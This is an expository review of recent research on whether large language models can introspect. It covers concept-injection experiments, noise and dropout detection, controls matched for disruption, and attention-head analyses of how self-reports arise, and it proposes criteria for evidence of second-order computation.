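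Byrne and Carruthers both explain self-knowledge without an inner monitor. On Byrne's view, a model could find out whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France by thinking about France. On Carruthers's view, inferring one's own states from outside evidence is a normal way of knowing them. Even on these views, success at the original reporting task wouldn't be enough to show introspection, because a model can predict a 0 or a 1 for a sentence without attributing any state to itself.

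Singh and colleagues criticise the first group of views. They accept that the inferential kind of introspection is easier to achieve, but say it is not what makes claims about introspective models interesting. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do, and that those researchers don't claim it has an inner monitor. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what readers will take a phrase like "introspective awareness" to mean. Someone who agrees with Byrne could accept all of Singh and colleagues' results and still reject their second condition.

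### Concept injection

Concept injection requires privileged access by design, so it lets researchers study second-order computation separately. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models from Anthropic, where he works. To get a vector for "dust", he recorded the model's hidden state just before it replied to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for the same request about other words:

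v(dust) = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added a multiple of the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The prompt was the same on trials without an injection, so the model could not tell from the prompt whether there had been one.

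Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

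In some failed trials, the injected concept clearly influenced the model's words without leading to a report. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." With stronger injections, the concept often took over the reply completely.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness includes a requirement much like second-order computation. If a researcher stimulates a model until it says "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may only have made the word "love" more likely. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a bias toward saying "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He considers a "yes" indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and says he has not shown this directly.

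A model could still pass with two simple mechanisms. The first produces a "yes" when a hidden state is unusual, as the norm rule does. The second is the ordinary tendency of an injected concept to make related words more likely. Together, they would produce "Yes, I detect an injected thought about dust" without anything in the model representing the thought as its own.

Lindsey did exclude several other explanations:

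- The injections might make the model say yes to everything. But they did not increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no.
- The model might claim to detect a thought because this lets it talk about the concept. He changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
- The model might respond only to the size of the change. But random vectors had to be longer than the concept vectors before it noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100.

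The last result counts against the simplest form of the norm rule, because that rule would respond equally to any two vectors that changed the norm by the same amount. The result is still compatible with a mechanism that responds to out-of-place concepts.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing that a model uses information about its own earlier states. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", on the model's behalf. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually said the answer was an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say the answer was intentional. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on its hidden states from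 before the answer. But the model may just have been judging whether "bread" fitted what came before, as it would if the sentence had mentioned a bakery.

Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable, that injection is unlike anything models normally encounter, and that the mechanisms could be shallow. The models also gave details of their experiences that he couldn't check and that they may have made up. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When he left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

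### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's hidden states were unusual on every trial with an injection, so a model that detected anything odd would give the same answers as one that specifically detected injections. Singh and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by adding trials in which the prompt pushes a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Think about sushi constantly". They call this the gaslight condition. The text affects the hidden states in the normal way, but the researchers add nothing to them.

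They could not test Lindsey's models, because outsiders have no access to the hidden states. They used open models instead, first with two possible answers and then with a third for prompt manipulation. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-27B with two answers, and for Llama-3.1-70B with three answers and one of the two wordings they tried. Each row adds up to about 100%, with a few invalid answers left out.

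| Model | What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injection" | Model answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, two answers | Nothing | 100% | 0% | Not offered |
| Gemma, two answers | Injected a concept | 86.9% | 10.9% | Not offered |
| Gemma, two answers | Pushed a concept in the prompt | 51.5% | 48.5% | Not offered |
| Llama, three answers | Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
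| Llama, three answers | Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama, three answers | Pushed a concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Gemma reported an injection on 48.5% of trials when the prompt pushed a concept, but on only 10.9% when the researchers injected one. A prompt that told Gemma to think constantly about sushi, and then asked about injected thoughts, made sushi a reasonable guess from the text alone. This could explain the 48.5% without any sensitivity to unusual hidden states. It can't explain the 10.9%, because the text on those trials was the same as on the trials where Gemma never reported an injection.

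Llama detected most of the real injections but attributed them to injection and to prompt manipulation almost equally often. When it reported that the researchers had done something, it answered "injection" 52% of the time for real injections (40.2 / 77.8) and 38% of the time for prompts that pushed a concept (17.3 / 45.0). Its answers therefore distinguished the two cases only weakly, and detection rates varied a lot between concepts. With the other wording, Singh and colleagues describe Llama's answers as close to chance.

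Oddly, Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of the trials in which the prompt explicitly told it to be obsessed with a concept. A model that misses such an instruction is having trouble with the task in general, so its mistakes may reveal little about introspection. The choice of injection layer may also have made the test harder. In the main Llama experiment, detection was best when Singh and colleagues injected the concept at layer 2 of 80, whereas in Opus 4.1 it was best about two-thirds of the way through the model. At such an early layer, an added concept probably affects the model much as a different word in the prompt would.

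Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two answers isn't evidence that these models can introspect. They don't claim that the models can't, and this limited conclusion seems right. They expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from prompts, and they cite a study in which Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections. It detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. But training can teach a model just this one task, so that result is weak evidence about whether models already monitor themselves.

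Passing the three-way test would not prove second-order computation either, because a model could learn the typical signs of an injection and connect them to the right answer. A model with a real monitor could also fail the test if the monitor represented the contents of a hidden state but not how they got there.

According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* that models detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably identify the concept, and often guess a common word instead. If so, a correct detection doesn't show that the model has read the content of the hidden state. Lindsey's figure of about 20% is less open to this objection, because he counted only replies that also named the concept, and a guess would rarely be right. But the concept could still have reached the reply through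 its ordinary effect on word choice.

### Noise and damage

A concept vector has a meaning, which might push the model towards a particular answer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this by using random disturbances. Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with some probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each number. The researchers disturbed the activations of every token in one of two sentences, at every layer, and asked the model which sentence it was.

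The researchers tested four open models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. With strong enough disturbances, all four identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen3 models reached 100%. To check that the disturbance didn't just make a sentence more likely to be chosen whatever the question, the researchers also asked ordinary questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model had a range of disturbance strengths that affected its choice of the disturbed sentence but left it at least 95% accurate on the ordinary questions. For noise in Llama-3.1-8B, this range was tiny, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.011.

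Noise has no meaning, so using it rules out the explanation that the meaning of an injected concept produces the answer. Sensitivity to anything unusual remains a good explanation. The ordinary questions had clear answers in the text, so they don't test whether the model would also choose the disturbed sentence when asked which one was badly written or hard to follow. If it did, it might not be distinguishing "disturbed" from "odd".

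Recognising the kind of disturbance would be harder to explain in this way. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing so. It nearly always answered "dropout", so as the disturbances became stronger, its accuracy rose from 96.2% to 99.2% for dropout but only from 4.3% to 15.5% for noise. With the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it no longer strongly preferred one answer, and it correctly identified noise up to 89.6% of the time. It also learned more easily from a correctly labelled pair of examples than from one with the labels swapped, whereas swapping the meaningless labels X and Y made little difference.

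The words "dropout" and "noise" therefore seem to have had some connection to the disturbances before the model saw any examples. Fornasiere and colleagues don't know where this connection came from, since the published descriptions of the models' training mention neither method. It also appeared in only one model. Another model, Olmo-3.1-32B, learned something else from the examples and tended to call the stronger disturbance "dropout".

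*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) raises a problem for experiments that compare concept vectors with random ones. Researchers usually give both the same norm. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses, so it disrupts the model less than a concept vector of the same norm. A model that responds only to disruption would then detect more of the concept vectors than the random ones, and could appear to recognise concepts.

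Ferrara proposes matching random vectors to concept vectors by how much they disrupt the model, rather than by length. For example, if a concept vector changes the model's next-token probabilities ten times as much as a random vector of the same length, the researcher would strengthen the random vector until the changes are equal. If the model still reports the concept vector more often, general disruption can't be the reason. The random vectors in Lindsey's comparison matched the length of strong concept vectors, so their low detection rate does not rule out that the model is responding to disruption.

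Ferrara also separates second-order access from what he calls first-order leakage, in which a disturbance travels through the model and changes the words of the report directly. One way to tell them apart is to make the intervention weaker and weaker. Let D be the change it causes in the model's output probabilities. The quantity of interest is:

m₀ = limit as D approaches 0 of (share of yeses with the intervention − share of yeses without it)

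If m₀ is above zero, the model still detects interventions that barely affect its output, which would be hard to explain by leakage. His definition of second-order access is less demanding than Singh and colleagues' second condition. It requires only that one part of the computation read or summarise the state of another, so that the report represents the change. A simple learned association can qualify.

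Ferrara altered the hidden states and components of eight open models with up to about 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models did no better than chance. A trial with an intervention received a higher detection score than one without 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%. Yet a linear probe recognised the interventions with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that he had trained for the task detected them almost perfectly.

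These checks make it unlikely that the test was too insensitive or that there was nothing to find. The information was in the hidden states, but the models did not use it in their answers. In the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, the answer never changed, but the model's stated confidence was lower after an intervention. The same measure rose to 0.647 when calculated from the confidence alone.

Ferrara's models include Llama-3.1-8B, which Fornasiere and colleagues found could choose the disturbed sentence. The type of intervention could matter, since Ferrara altered particular components while Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a whole sentence at every layer. The form of the question could matter too. A model that always answers "no" to a yes-or-no question will score at chance even if it has a faint signal, while a choice between two sentences lets that signal affect the answer. A null result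 from yes-or-no questions is therefore weaker evidence against access than it looks.

Ferrara only partly met his own standard. He matched the damage for one model, overshot for a second, and used random vectors of a fixed length for the other six. This doesn't undermine his negative result, because none of the models could even distinguish an intervention from no intervention, but it would matter for a future model that could.

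### Tracing how the report arises

Behaviour alone may never separate a monitor from a simple detector, so some researchers have looked for the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, describes two stages. Features that carry evidence of an injection suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce the default answer that nothing has happened. This summary comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), by Zou, Sun and colleagues, who caution that Macar and colleagues analysed a trained approximation of parts of the model, which may not exactly match the model's own computation.

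Zou and colleagues examine the model's attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention step. They list ten tokens, inject a concept at one of them or at none, and ask the model for the position or "none". They read only the first token of the answer, so it can't be based on anything the model has already written in its answer. Choosing among ten positions also avoids a problem with yes-or-no questions. Zou and colleagues report that Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that part of the apparent detection was a general shift towards saying yes, but that harder tests with ten sentences still gave positive results.

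Averaged over six ways of labelling the ten positions, Qwen3-4B chose the correct position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%, where guessing would give 10%. The models rarely chose a position when its token was replaced with the word for the concept and nothing was injected, so the text does not explain their accuracy.

Zou and colleagues then injected random directions with the same norm as the concept vectors. The models chose the right position 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of the time, and chose any position about as rarely as when there was no injection. They take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector, which should have responded to both kinds of vector.

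Ferrara's objection applies here, since the random directions probably did less damage than the concept directions. The comparison was also uneven because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best, but did not select the random directions this way. Fornasiere and colleagues' models noticed random noise when it affected a whole sentence at every layer, so models may notice a random change only when it is disruptive enough. Repeating the ten-position task with random and concept directions that do equal damage would test this.

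The experiments on attention heads are harder to dismiss. Zou and colleagues ran the model with and without an injection, and copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other. They found that 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any position, and that one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. When the gate outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router's position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's on only 3% to 5%. When the gate outputs came from a run without an injection, the models often answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a position.

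This rules out a direct link from the information about position to the answer, because another process controls whether the model uses that information. Zou and colleagues consider this indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. They also argue that introspection and anomaly detection aren't mutually exclusive, because detecting an anomaly inside oneself can be the first stage of introspection.

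The size of the change did not explain their results well either. They scaled every injection to the same multiple of the original hidden state's norm, so a rule that depended only on the norm would not explain why the models located some concepts much better than others. For the easier concepts, the main change that reached the gate heads was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large. Other factors, mainly better alignment with what the heads respond to, made their response a further 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong.

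However, a mechanism can have two stages without representing anything about itself. A fire alarm panel, for example, may have one circuit that sounds the alarm and another that lights up the room number. To test whether the gate heads are specific to introspection, researchers could give the model an ordinary task with the same structure, such as finding the one misspelled word among ten or answering "none". If the same heads controlled that answer, they would be part of a general mechanism for finding the odd one out. Zou and colleagues have not tested this. They used one injection layer and strength per model, studied no model above 12 billion parameters, and examined only attention heads, leaving out the small neural network in each layer.

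### What would count as evidence of second-order computation?

Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. As a working rule, they treat a self-report as no evidence of introspection if the circuit that produces it is much like those behind the model's other behaviour. They compare this to a debate about whether monkeys monitor their own uncertainty. Some researchers argued that they do, others explained the same behaviour without self-monitoring, and progress eventually required evidence from the brain as well. Singh and colleagues think it is realistic to ask for similar internal evidence from language models, because researchers can observe every step of a model's computation. They describe three properties that would strengthen the case for introspection without settling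 it.

The first is suitable generalisation. If a feature represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality, including concepts, noise and missing components. A feature that responded only to concept vectors would represent something narrower, or nothing at all. Fornasiere and colleagues show that models can respond to noise, and Zou and colleagues have found heads involved in reporting concepts, but neither study tests whether the same part of a model handles both noise and concepts.

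The second is downstream use, which means that other processes in the model should use the feature as information about how the model is working, for example to express less certainty or to correct an answer. The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's confidence after an intervention looks a little like this, but damage to the hidden states could lower the confidence directly, just as it could lower the quality of an answer. To show downstream use, a researcher would have to find the feature that carries the information and show that changing this feature alone changes the confidence.

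The third is a separation between what the feature represents and the cue that activates it. For the norm rule, Singh and colleagues suggest testing hidden states with a high norm but no intervention, and interventions that don't produce a high norm. A researcher could do the second by injecting a vector v with strength α and then shrinking the result back to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖

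The new state h′ has the same norm as h but points in a different direction. An intervention detector should respond to h′ and ignore an untouched hidden state with a large norm, whereas a norm detector would do the opposite.
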